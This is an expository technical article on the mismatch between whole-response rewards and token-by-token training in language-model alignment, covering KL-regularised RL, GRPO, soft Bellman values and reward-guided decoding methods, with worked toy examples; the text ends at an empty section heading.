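# Mismatches between token-level and sequence-level objectives in language model alignment

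## How a model writes token by token and is judged on the whole response

A large language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Alignment training, which aims to make a model's answers helpful, correct and safe, usually starts from a judgement of a finished answer, such as whether a person preferred it to another or whether its final number was right. The training algorithm then has to turn that judgement into changes to individual next-token choices. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a mismatch between the reward, which applies to the whole sequence, and the unit of optimisation, which is usually the token. It had been unclear when optimising token by token improves the reward for the whole sequence. A quantity is sequence-level if it depends on the whole response, and token-level if it concerns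 the choice of one token given the text before it.

### Next-token probabilities

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response, whose last token is a special end-of-sequence token. The prefix at step $t$, written $(x, y_{<t})$, is the prompt together with the response tokens so far. A transformer, the standard neural network for language, turns the prefix into a vector. As *Thinking into the Future* (2026) sets out, an "un-embedding" layer maps that vector to one score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

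$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the vocabulary, so the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one. This is called local normalisation because it is done separately at each step. The system draws a token, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws the end-of-sequence token. In reinforcement learning (RL) terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token after a prefix.

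By the product rule of probability, the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of the next-token probabilities is exactly the probability of the response. It needs no normalising, because if every next-token distribution sums to one, the distribution over responses does too, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out. This holds only if generation stops. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, assume that it stops with probability one, which a maximum response length guarantees in practice.

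Training code works with logarithms because the product of many token probabilities becomes tiny. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-46}$ but a log-probability of about −105. Han and Hu also note that sampling a response takes one step per token, while a single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response.

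Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After A, the second token is A or B with probability 0.5 each; after B, it is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The four responses AA, AB, BA and BB then have probabilities 0.40, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02.

### Rewards and the KL-regularised objective

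A reward function gives each finished response a single number $R(x, y)$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that number comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, describe the usual recipe. Labellers rank several responses to a prompt, typically four to nine, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The reward model $r$ then learns to predict the winner of each pair through the Bradley–Terry formula,

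$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. For mathematics and code a program can often do the judging, by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Rewards of this kind are "verifiable rewards". In both cases the score normally waits for the end of the response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommends running the reward model only at the end-of-sequence token and penalising overlong responses separately, because truncated answers are unlike the text the reward model learned from and get unpredictable scores.

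Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, when the only objective is to maximise expected reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, or on the few that tie for first place. Neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. Korbak et al. cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as the practical symptom.

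The common remedy is a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses from $\pi$, measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes that the same formula covers learned and verifiable rewards, which differ only in where $R$ comes from.

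This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The proof, which Lambert gives in full, is short. Solve the first equation for $R$ and substitute the result into the objective. What remains is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

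The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

If BA earns a reward of 1 in the toy model, the other responses earn 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, the weight of BA grows from 0.18 to $0.18 \times e^2 \approx 1.33$. $Z$ is then about 2.15, and the new probability of BA is 0.62. The probabilities of the other three responses all shrink by the same factor. The probability of BA would rise only to 0.21 with $\beta = 5$, but would exceed 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty therefore stops the collapse only if $\beta$ is not too small relative to the differences in reward.

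The constant $Z(x)$ normalises globally: each prompt has one constant, which is a sum over every possible response. Computing this sum is infeasible for real models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ sequences of length 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that training instead samples responses, scores them and updates the policy step by step. The model also can't apply a global constant directly, because it outputs only locally normalised next-token distributions. In the toy example, the probability of starting with B has to rise from 0.20 to 0.63, even though the token that determines the reward comes later. The token-by-token form of $\pi^*$ gives the exact rule for such shifts.

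Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this reading, training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the trained model approximates a good target poorly, which may happen because the network cannot represent that target. They also argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, a stronger claim than the algebra supports. They concede that their account does not yet explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as the learning rate.

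Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with verifiable rewards and that many reasoning systems are trained without them. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), all correct responses tie for the maximum reward, and the objective no longer determines how to divide probability among them.

### One choice or a chain of choices

There are two standard ways to describe generation. In the sequence-level description, the model chooses one response from the set of all responses and receives the reward $R(x, y)$. In RL theory, a one-step problem like this is a bandit, or a contextual bandit when the choice depends on an input such as a prompt.

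Han and Hu define generation at the token level as a Markov decision process. The state at step $t$ is the prefix, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old prefix with the token attached. Every action earns zero reward except the end-of-sequence token, which earns $R(x, y)$. The process does not discount later rewards. Lambert defends that choice by arguing that the reward scores the completed text, so reducing earlier tokens' share of it would be arbitrary.

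Researchers disagree about which description suits language models. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for treating the whole generation as one action, since the reward arrives only at the end. *SPPO* (2026) does the same for long reasoning problems, so it only has to estimate how solvable the prompt is. Methods that train a separate network to predict the reward from each prefix need the token-level description. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats a single-turn task as a bandit over responses, but treats a task where a tool or user replies between turns as a multi-step decision process, even when each response counts as one action.

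### Why the two descriptions give the same gradient

For the simplest training algorithm, REINFORCE, the choice makes no difference. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and start from the sequence-level view without a KL penalty. The expected reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y)$. Its gradient, the direction in which small parameter changes raise it fastest, follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$:

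$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

In the token-level view, each token is an action, and the policy gradient multiplies each action's log-probability gradient by the total reward that follows the action. Here all the reward comes at the end and is not discounted, so the total after every token is $R(x, y)$, and the formula is the same as the sequence-level one. The two formulas agree for each sampled response, not just on average.

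In the toy model, REINFORCE and direct differentiation of the expected reward give the same gradient with respect to $z_B$, the score of token B at the first step. Only BA earns a reward. The model produces BA with probability 0.18, and the derivative of $\log \pi(B)$ with respect to $z_B$ is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so REINFORCE gives $0.18 \times 0.8 = 0.144$. Differentiating the expected reward $\pi(B) \times 0.9$ directly gives $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.144$.

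The argument still holds with a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues show that the penalty only replaces $R(x,y)$ with $R(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, because the extra term from differentiating the logarithm averages to zero. The argument also holds when tools or users supply some of the text. The probability of that text does not depend on $\theta$, so the sum runs over only the model's own tokens. However, when Wang and colleagues write REINFORCE for language models, they multiply the sum by $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response length. The derivation does not produce this factor. Adding it is a choice about how to average the loss, and it changes how much responses of different lengths count.

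The result holds only for on-policy responses, those sampled from the current policy, and even then the gradient is right only on average. If a 1,000-token response succeeds because of one good step, REINFORCE raises the probability of all 1,000 tokens, and averaging out this noise takes many samples.

### Advantages and groups of responses

The usual first step in reducing noise is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, the expected gradient stays the same, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. *Back to Basics* suggests using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. The difference $R(x,y) - b$ is an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the baseline.

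Each token also has an advantage. Let $V$ be the expected final reward from a prefix. When the reward comes only at the end, a token's advantage is the change in $V$ it causes. In the toy model, the expected reward is 0.18 at the start, 0.90 after B, and 1 after BA, so the advantage of B is 0.72 and that of the following A is 0.10. They add up to 0.82, the advantage of the whole response ($1 - 0.18$). A sequence-level method would give both tokens 0.82. Both weightings have the same expected gradient, but the token-level one requires knowing $V$ for every prefix.

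Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, avoids estimating $V$ by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing them. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token of that response gets the same $A_i$. If two of eight responses are correct, with reward 1 against 0, the tokens of the correct ones get about +1.73 and those of the others −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the prompt teaches nothing.

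The group mean is nearly a valid baseline. It includes the response's own reward, but Han and Hu show that this only scales the gradient by $(G-1)/G$, which the learning rate can absorb. Dividing by the standard deviation does introduce a bias, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. It multiplies the advantages by about 3 when one response in eight is correct, and by 2 when four are. Prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore gain weight. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to remove this bias, but notes that a rare success on a hard problem may be worth amplifying.

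### Leaving the base case

Strictly on-policy samples are rare in large training runs. When responses come from a different or older policy $\mu$, they are off-policy, and the standard correction uses an importance ratio, the probability under the policy in training divided by the probability under the policy that did the sampling. A single token has one, and the ratio of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios:

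$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t$$

When the two policies are identical, every ratio equals one. Once they differ, weighting each token by its own ratio gives a different gradient from weighting the whole response by the product of its tokens' ratios.

The mismatch in RL training thus comes from what engineers add to plain REINFORCE. They take several gradient steps on one batch, so the later steps use samples from an outdated model. They generate text with one software engine and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. In mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, the two engines may also activate different parameters. Engineers limit importance ratios token by token, estimate token advantages with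 imperfect value networks, average losses over length and apply KL penalties per token. Supervised training and offline preference optimisation differ from REINFORCE even more, since they learn from fixed responses, and decoding methods alter next-token probabilities without using gradients.

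## The exact token-by-token form of a whole-response target

The KL-regularised optimum $\pi^*$ has an exact token-by-token form. Each of its next-token probabilities is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the possible continuations of the response.

### The next-token rule

Write $s$ for a prefix and $sa$ for the same prefix with the token $a$ attached. Under any distribution over responses, the probability of $a$ after $s$ is the total probability of the responses that begin with $sa$, divided by the total for those that begin with $s$. For $\pi^*$ the constant $Z(x)$ appears in both totals and cancels:

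$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{y \text{ begins with } sa} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y \text{ begins with } s} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The reference probability of a response is the probability of its prefix times the probability of the completion given that prefix. Taking the prefix outside each sum leaves averages over the completions that the reference model would write:

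$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid sa\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big]}$$

The lookahead value of a prefix is the logarithm of this average, converted back into units of reward:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big], \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(V(sa) - V(s))/\beta}$$

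*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent rule. Since $V(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, a sampler only needs $V(sa)$ for each candidate. It multiplies each candidate's reference probability by $e^{V(sa)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

$V$ equals the reward for a finished response and $\beta \log Z(x)$ for the prompt alone. Multiplying the rule over all the steps of a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R - V(x))/\beta}$, which is the whole-response optimum. The rule also explains the shift in the earlier toy model, where only BA earned a reward and $\beta$ was 0.5. The average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is 1 after A and about 6.75 after B, so A has weight $0.8 \times 1$ and B has weight $0.2 \times 6.75$, and the probability of starting with B rises from 0.2 to 0.63.

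In the discussion of token advantages, $V$ meant the plain expected reward. From here on, $V$ is the lookahead value, and $M(s)$ is the expected reward if the reference model finishes the response.

### The soft Bellman recursion

The lookahead value of a prefix follows from the values one token later:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V(sa)/\beta}$$

This is a soft Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the value of the best next state, and the soft version replaces the maximum with a smooth average that gives more weight to higher values. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) derives the equation for general RL problems and recovers the hard maximum as the temperature, here $\beta$, goes to zero. The recursion is linear in $W(s) = e^{V(s)/\beta}$, because $W(s)$ is the average of $W(sa)$ over the reference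 model's next tokens. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out this linearity for problems in which an action leads to exactly one next state, as appending a token does.

Applying the earlier identity for $J(\pi)$ to the completions of a prefix $s$ shows that $V(s)$ is the highest value of expected reward minus the KL penalty that any way of continuing from $s$ can achieve. $V(s)$ is therefore calculated with later tokens also following the optimal rule, whereas $M(s)$ is calculated with the reference model writing them. $V$ always lies between $M$ and the reward of the best possible completion. It is close to $M$ when $\beta$ is large and close to the best completion's reward when $\beta$ is small.

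The derivation requires the policy to choose every token. If a tool or a user supplies part of the text, the policy cannot change how likely each reply is, so the general soft Bellman equation takes the plain average of $V$ over the possible replies. Averaging exponentials over replies, as it does over the policy's own tokens, would overvalue risky tool calls.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model picks the first token, A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The response earns reward 1 with probability 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B, and otherwise earns 0. Suppose also that $e^{1/\beta} = 9$, so $\beta$ is about 0.455.

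The average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 = 1.8$ after A and $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 = 5$ after B, so the exact rule picks A with probability $1.8/6.8 = 0.265$. The rule also changes the rest of the response, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$ after A and from 0.5 to $4.5/5 = 0.9$ after B. The average reward is $0.265 \times 0.5 + 0.735 \times 0.9 = 0.794$.

The table compares this rule with three other ways of scoring the first token. All four treat the rest of the response in the same, exact way.

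| Score given to the prefix | A | B | Probability of A | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead value $V$ | 0.268 | 0.732 | 0.265 | 0.794 | 0.557 |
| Expected reward $M$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.783 | 0.556 |
| Reward of the best completion | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| No score (first token untouched) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.500 |

Scoring by the best completion doesn't distinguish the two first tokens, because both can still lead to a reward of 1. The expected reward $M$ does nearly as well as $V$, but that is partly luck. For example, $M$ is 0.5 both for a prefix that always earns 0.5 and for one that earns 1 or 0 with equal chance. The exact rule with the same $\beta$ favours the uncertain prefix by 5 to 3, because the choice of later tokens can make the good outcome more likely.

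With a reward of 0 or 1, $V$ depends only on the probability $p$ that the reference model succeeds from the prefix, since $W = 1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the exact probability of A falls to $0.1/0.6 = 0.167$. The values of A and B both approach 1 in that limit, but the rule divides their difference by $\beta$, so the ratio of their weights tends to 1 to 5. Scoring by the best completion would still give A a probability of one half, which would also earn the full reward but at a greater distance from the reference model.

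*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) studies token targets that use ordinary advantages, which are the changes in $M$. In the example, these targets give the probabilities in the row for $M$. Zhang proves that the token targets multiply to the whole-response optimum only if their accumulated local normalisers are the same for every response. The condition fails in the example because the normaliser at the second step is about 1.44 after A and 1.67 after B. Replacing the advantages with soft values recovers the optimum. Zhang still develops the advantage-based version because its gradient can be computed from final rewards without a value network.

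### What a token-by-token model can represent

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) generalise this conversion in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. An autoregressive model normalises over the next token at each step, while an energy-based model scores whole responses and, like $\pi^*$, normalises over all of them. For responses of bounded length, they prove an exact one-to-one correspondence between the two classes of model and derive the soft Bellman recursion from the product rule of probability alone. Generating one token at a time therefore does not rule out any whole-response target that gives every response nonzero probability.

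Recovering a whole-response score from next-token scores takes computation proportional to the vocabulary size times the length, but the reverse conversion takes computation exponential in the length because the recursion has to visit every possible continuation. Blondel and colleagues checked the correspondence on synthetic models small enough to compute the sums exactly. They trained one network to score whole sequences and another to predict next tokens, and both reached the same minimum loss. After conversion, the two networks' scores also agreed.

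These results hold for functions stored as tables with a separate entry for every prefix. A real network can only approximate such a table. Blondel and colleagues bound the resulting KL divergence by $2T$ times the largest error in any next-token score, where $T$ is the maximum length. For 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 20 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much. They also cite a theorem that some transformer can reach any desired accuracy, though its internal vectors must grow with the vocabulary. They acknowledge that the next-token network has the harder task. It must estimate the value of all possible futures from the prefix alone, whereas a scorer of whole responses can read the full text.

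The exact token-by-token form of a target may be too slow to compute. Take a language model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the length, and a yes-or-no check on finished responses that also runs in polynomial time. The target is the model's own distribution restricted to responses that pass. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, unless P = NP, for some such pairs no polynomial-time autoregressive model can produce exactly the set of passing responses, let alone with the right probabilities. These targets are still "representable", in that the right next-token probabilities exist, but the term leaves open whether a network can compute them in the time available for one token.

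Reinforcement learning trains the policy toward the needed probabilities without computing $V$ explicitly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as a sampler that replaces the intractable sums over futures with the outputs of a network. If training reached the optimum, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference at each token would equal the change in $V$, so the policy would contain the values implicitly.

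### The cost of computing the value

Without $V$, one exact way to sample from $\pi^*$ is to draw complete responses from the reference model and accept each with probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$. The expected number of draws grows with the largest ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over whole responses. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this ratio can reach $2^T$ for a response of $T$ tokens, even when no single token's probability more than doubles. With exact values of $V$, the sampler makes the same correction one token at a time, and the computation grows only in proportion to $T$ times the largest per-token ratio.

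Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show that the exact values can be hard to compute even when the requirement only fixes the response's length. They construct a model that first writes a random string of zeros and ones, which encodes a true-or-false setting for each variable in a logical formula. If the setting makes the formula true, the model stops. Otherwise it writes one more symbol before stopping. The probability of the shorter length is then the fraction of settings that make the formula true. A general method for computing such probabilities could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula, which is #P-hard and so at least as difficult as every problem in NP.

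This is a worst case, and Pachet and Roy list easy ones. Requiring a particular opening takes no extra computation, because generation starts from it. If the model's next-token distribution depends on the past only through a small number of states, dynamic programming computes the values for many kinds of constraint. A transformer has no such small set of states, because its next-token distribution can depend on the entire prefix. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that a neural network that scores whole texts is a second obstacle, because it usually does not break down into parts that a program could sum separately.

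Sampling completions gives an unbiased estimate of $W(s)$, but the estimate is unreliable when $\beta$ is small. Suppose that one completion in a thousand succeeds and $\beta = 0.1$. A success then counts as $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ and a failure as 1, so $W$ is about 23. A sample of 100 completions contains no success 90 percent of the time, in which case the estimate is 1.

The usual alternative is to train a network on such samples, but its errors can add up over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a reference model that picks a, b or c uniformly at every step, with a target that forbids c. The correct sampler therefore picks a and b equally often. Suppose the learned value is too high by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ whenever the latest token is a. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the sampler picks a with probability 0.524 at every step. Over 10,000 tokens, it produces about 5,240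 a's on average, while the correct sampler averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the two distributions hardly overlap. In general, the gap between the distributions grows with $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the length, until they have almost no overlap.

In the second example, the learned value is correct but one token late, so it is the same for every candidate at the current step. The sampler therefore reproduces the reference model, even though the estimate is never off by more than a factor of two.

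Errors need not build up like this if the learned values satisfy the recursion exactly. They are then the true values of a slightly different reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the final error stays comparable to the error in the values. A separately trained network rarely meets that condition. For inconsistent values, they propose an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes erases the last token instead of adding a new one. In the long run, this random walk through the tree of partial responses visits finished responses with probabilities proportional to $\pi^*$, even if the values of partial responses are imperfect, provided the scores of finished responses are correct. In tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB came closer to the target distribution than the simpler samplers.

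### Reward-guided decoding and arbitrary prefix scores

Reward-guided decoding applies the next-token rule to a frozen model while it writes, with some other score in place of $V$. The score of a candidate token is

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + w\, r(x, sa),$$

where $w$ plays the part of $1/\beta$ and $r$ is usually a reward model. The system picks the highest-scoring token or samples from the softmax of the scores. Nobody has to fine-tune the large model, and one reward model can serve several. An early method, ARGS, simply gave the unfinished response to a reward model that had learned only from complete ones.

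Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only on finished responses is not guaranteed to score prefixes correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of two finished responses, so a reward model can reach the minimum loss while giving prefixes any scores at all. For instance, it could give 0 to every unfinished response and the correct reward to every finished one. Guided decoding would then follow the reference model up to the last token, as in the bottom row of the table above.

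The theorem concerns what the loss allows, and a trained network may still give sensible scores to prefixes because an unfinished answer resembles a finished one. The paper's experiments suggest that it often does. GPT2-large's summaries of Reddit posts received an average score of 1.57 from a separate reward model with ARGS, and −0.11 without guidance. On UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, the score rose much less, from −0.18 to 0.01, with standard errors of 0.12.

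### Repairs and what they target

PARGS, the fix proposed by Rashid and colleagues, trains the reward model on prefixes as well. It cuts the preferred and the rejected response to the same length and labels the first prefix as the better one, for every length. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a response continuing the first would beat a response continuing the second, under the distribution of the preference data. This probability is meaningful, but it differs from $V$ because it depends on which continuations the dataset happens to contain and averages wins instead of exponentiated rewards. In their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting token rule is proportional to a ratio of two different KL-regularised policies, one for prefixes of each length, and they accept this discrepancy to keep the method fast.

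Controlled decoding, a method by Mudgal and colleagues, learns $M$ by completing prefixes with the reference model, scoring the results and training a network to predict the average score. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that this expected value is the best possible score when a search commits to one prefix and returns a single completion drawn from it without further guidance. When guidance continues to the end of the response, $M$ undervalues prefixes with a few excellent completions among many poor ones. The paper also warns that a search should discard a prefix for good only if its check never rejects a salvageable one, and learned scores rarely come with such a guarantee.

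A follow-up, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticises both PARGS and controlled decoding. In its counterexample to controlled decoding, one prefix leads to rewards of 6 or −6 with equal chance and another always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding scores the second prefix higher, although the best response starts with the first. The paper concludes that a prefix score should not depend on the reference model at all, and proposes the constraint

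$$V_{\max}(s) = \max_a V_{\max}(sa),$$

which gives every prefix the reward of its best completion.

This is the hard Bellman equation, which drops the reference probabilities that the soft one contains. It makes sense for finding the highest-reward response, but the KL-regularised target depends on the reference model by definition. In the counterexample, the lookahead value of the first prefix is $\beta \log\big(\tfrac12 e^{6/\beta} + \tfrac12 e^{-6/\beta}\big)$, which is above 4 when $\beta$ is less than about 3 and below 4 when $\beta$ is larger. Whether the gamble is worth taking therefore depends on how heavily the objective penalises steering away from the bad outcome. The best-completion score omits this penalty, and in the A/B example it gives no guidance on the first token.

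The practical gain in the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues comes from a reward model that scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass, whereas most reward-guided methods run the reward model once for each candidate token. The average time to generate a Reddit summary fell from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. The single-pass design does not depend on the best-completion constraint, so a network trained on the soft recursion could use it too.

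Process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, can come closer to $V$. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability $p$ that the final answer will be correct given the solution so far. If the reference model writes the continuations and the reward is 0 or 1, the formula $W = 1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ converts $p$ into the exact value. Using $p$ directly as the score gives $M$ instead. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the most direct way to target $V$, which is to train a network to predict the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over sampled completions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this converges to $W$. Sequential Monte Carlo methods learn similar functions.

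An autoregressive reward model replaces the prefix score with a second language model $\pi_r$. The reward of a response is the sum of its token log-probabilities under $\pi_r$, and decoding samples the next token in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \pi_r(a \mid s)^{\lambda}$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, argue that such a model can guide another language model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could reach under the KL-regularised objective. Some $\pi_r$ does achieve this at every step, but the training loss is again a Bradley–Terry comparison of full responses and does not select that $\pi_r$.

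In the A/B example, suppose the second token is either good, with reward 1, or bad, with reward 0. A perfectly trained $\pi_r$ gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, which is 9 for the two good responses and 1 for the two bad ones. Its probability of starting with A is then 0.5, so with $\lambda = 1$ it gives no guidance on the first token, and the average reward is 0.70. Although $\pi_r$ takes later tokens into account, it gives the good completions of A and B equal weight, while the reference model produces a good completion with probability 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. Chen and colleagues write the guided distribution with one normalising constant per prompt, but they normalise at every step when they decode, and the two versions generally differ.

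The method can still help. Chen and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model to guide LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They built their preference data without human labels, merging the model's responses to several altered copies of an image into the preferred answer and using its response to the original as the rejected one. They report gains of 8.6 percent on MMVet, a test of general ability, and 6.7 percent on POPE, a test of whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the picture. Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for the methods that fine-tuned LLaVA itself.

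### Comparisons of prefix scores

Experiments do not yet rank the prefix scores consistently. When Rashid and colleagues tested these methods on Reddit summaries in 2024, PARGS averaged 2.36, ARGS 1.57 and controlled decoding 0.32. Best-of-$N$, which samples several complete responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, averaged 2.2 with ten samples, and a model fine-tuned with RL averaged 2.41. Each average covers 100 responses and has a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.3, so PARGS, best-of-$N$ and RL are effectively tied. On dialogue, best-of-$N$ clearly outperformed PARGS, averaging 0.17 against −0.88.

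In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of the methods. They guided Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B with a reward for helpfulness minus a weighted cost for harm, and tested them on 1,024 prompts. Among the methods that score prefixes, a version of controlled decoding did best, and ARGS and PARGS did poorly. According to separate reward models, all the prefix-scoring methods made the Llama model's answers less helpful but also less harmful than the unguided model's. Among the methods that leave the model frozen, best-of-$N$ balanced helpfulness and harm best, but fine-tuning with separate reward and cost models did better still.

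Chittepu and colleagues attribute the ranking to the methods' different targets. ARGS uses scores that its training did not determine, PARGS relies on the assumption that prefixes inherit the full response's label, and controlled decoding estimates future reward. This explanation fits the theory, but no experiment in the paper tests it in isolation. The 2024 tests, which used other models, other tasks and a different variant of controlled decoding, produced the opposite ranking for the same targets. Neither comparison includes a decoder that targets $V$ itself, so neither measures how much reward is lost by using the wrong target.

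Best-of-$N$ avoids the question because it scores only complete responses, which are what its reward model was trained on. However, drawing ten samples instead of one adds nine times the base model's work for a single response. PARGS with ten candidates per token added 4.3 times the base model's work for GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose reward model was about 20 times smaller.

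## Errors from normalising each token separately

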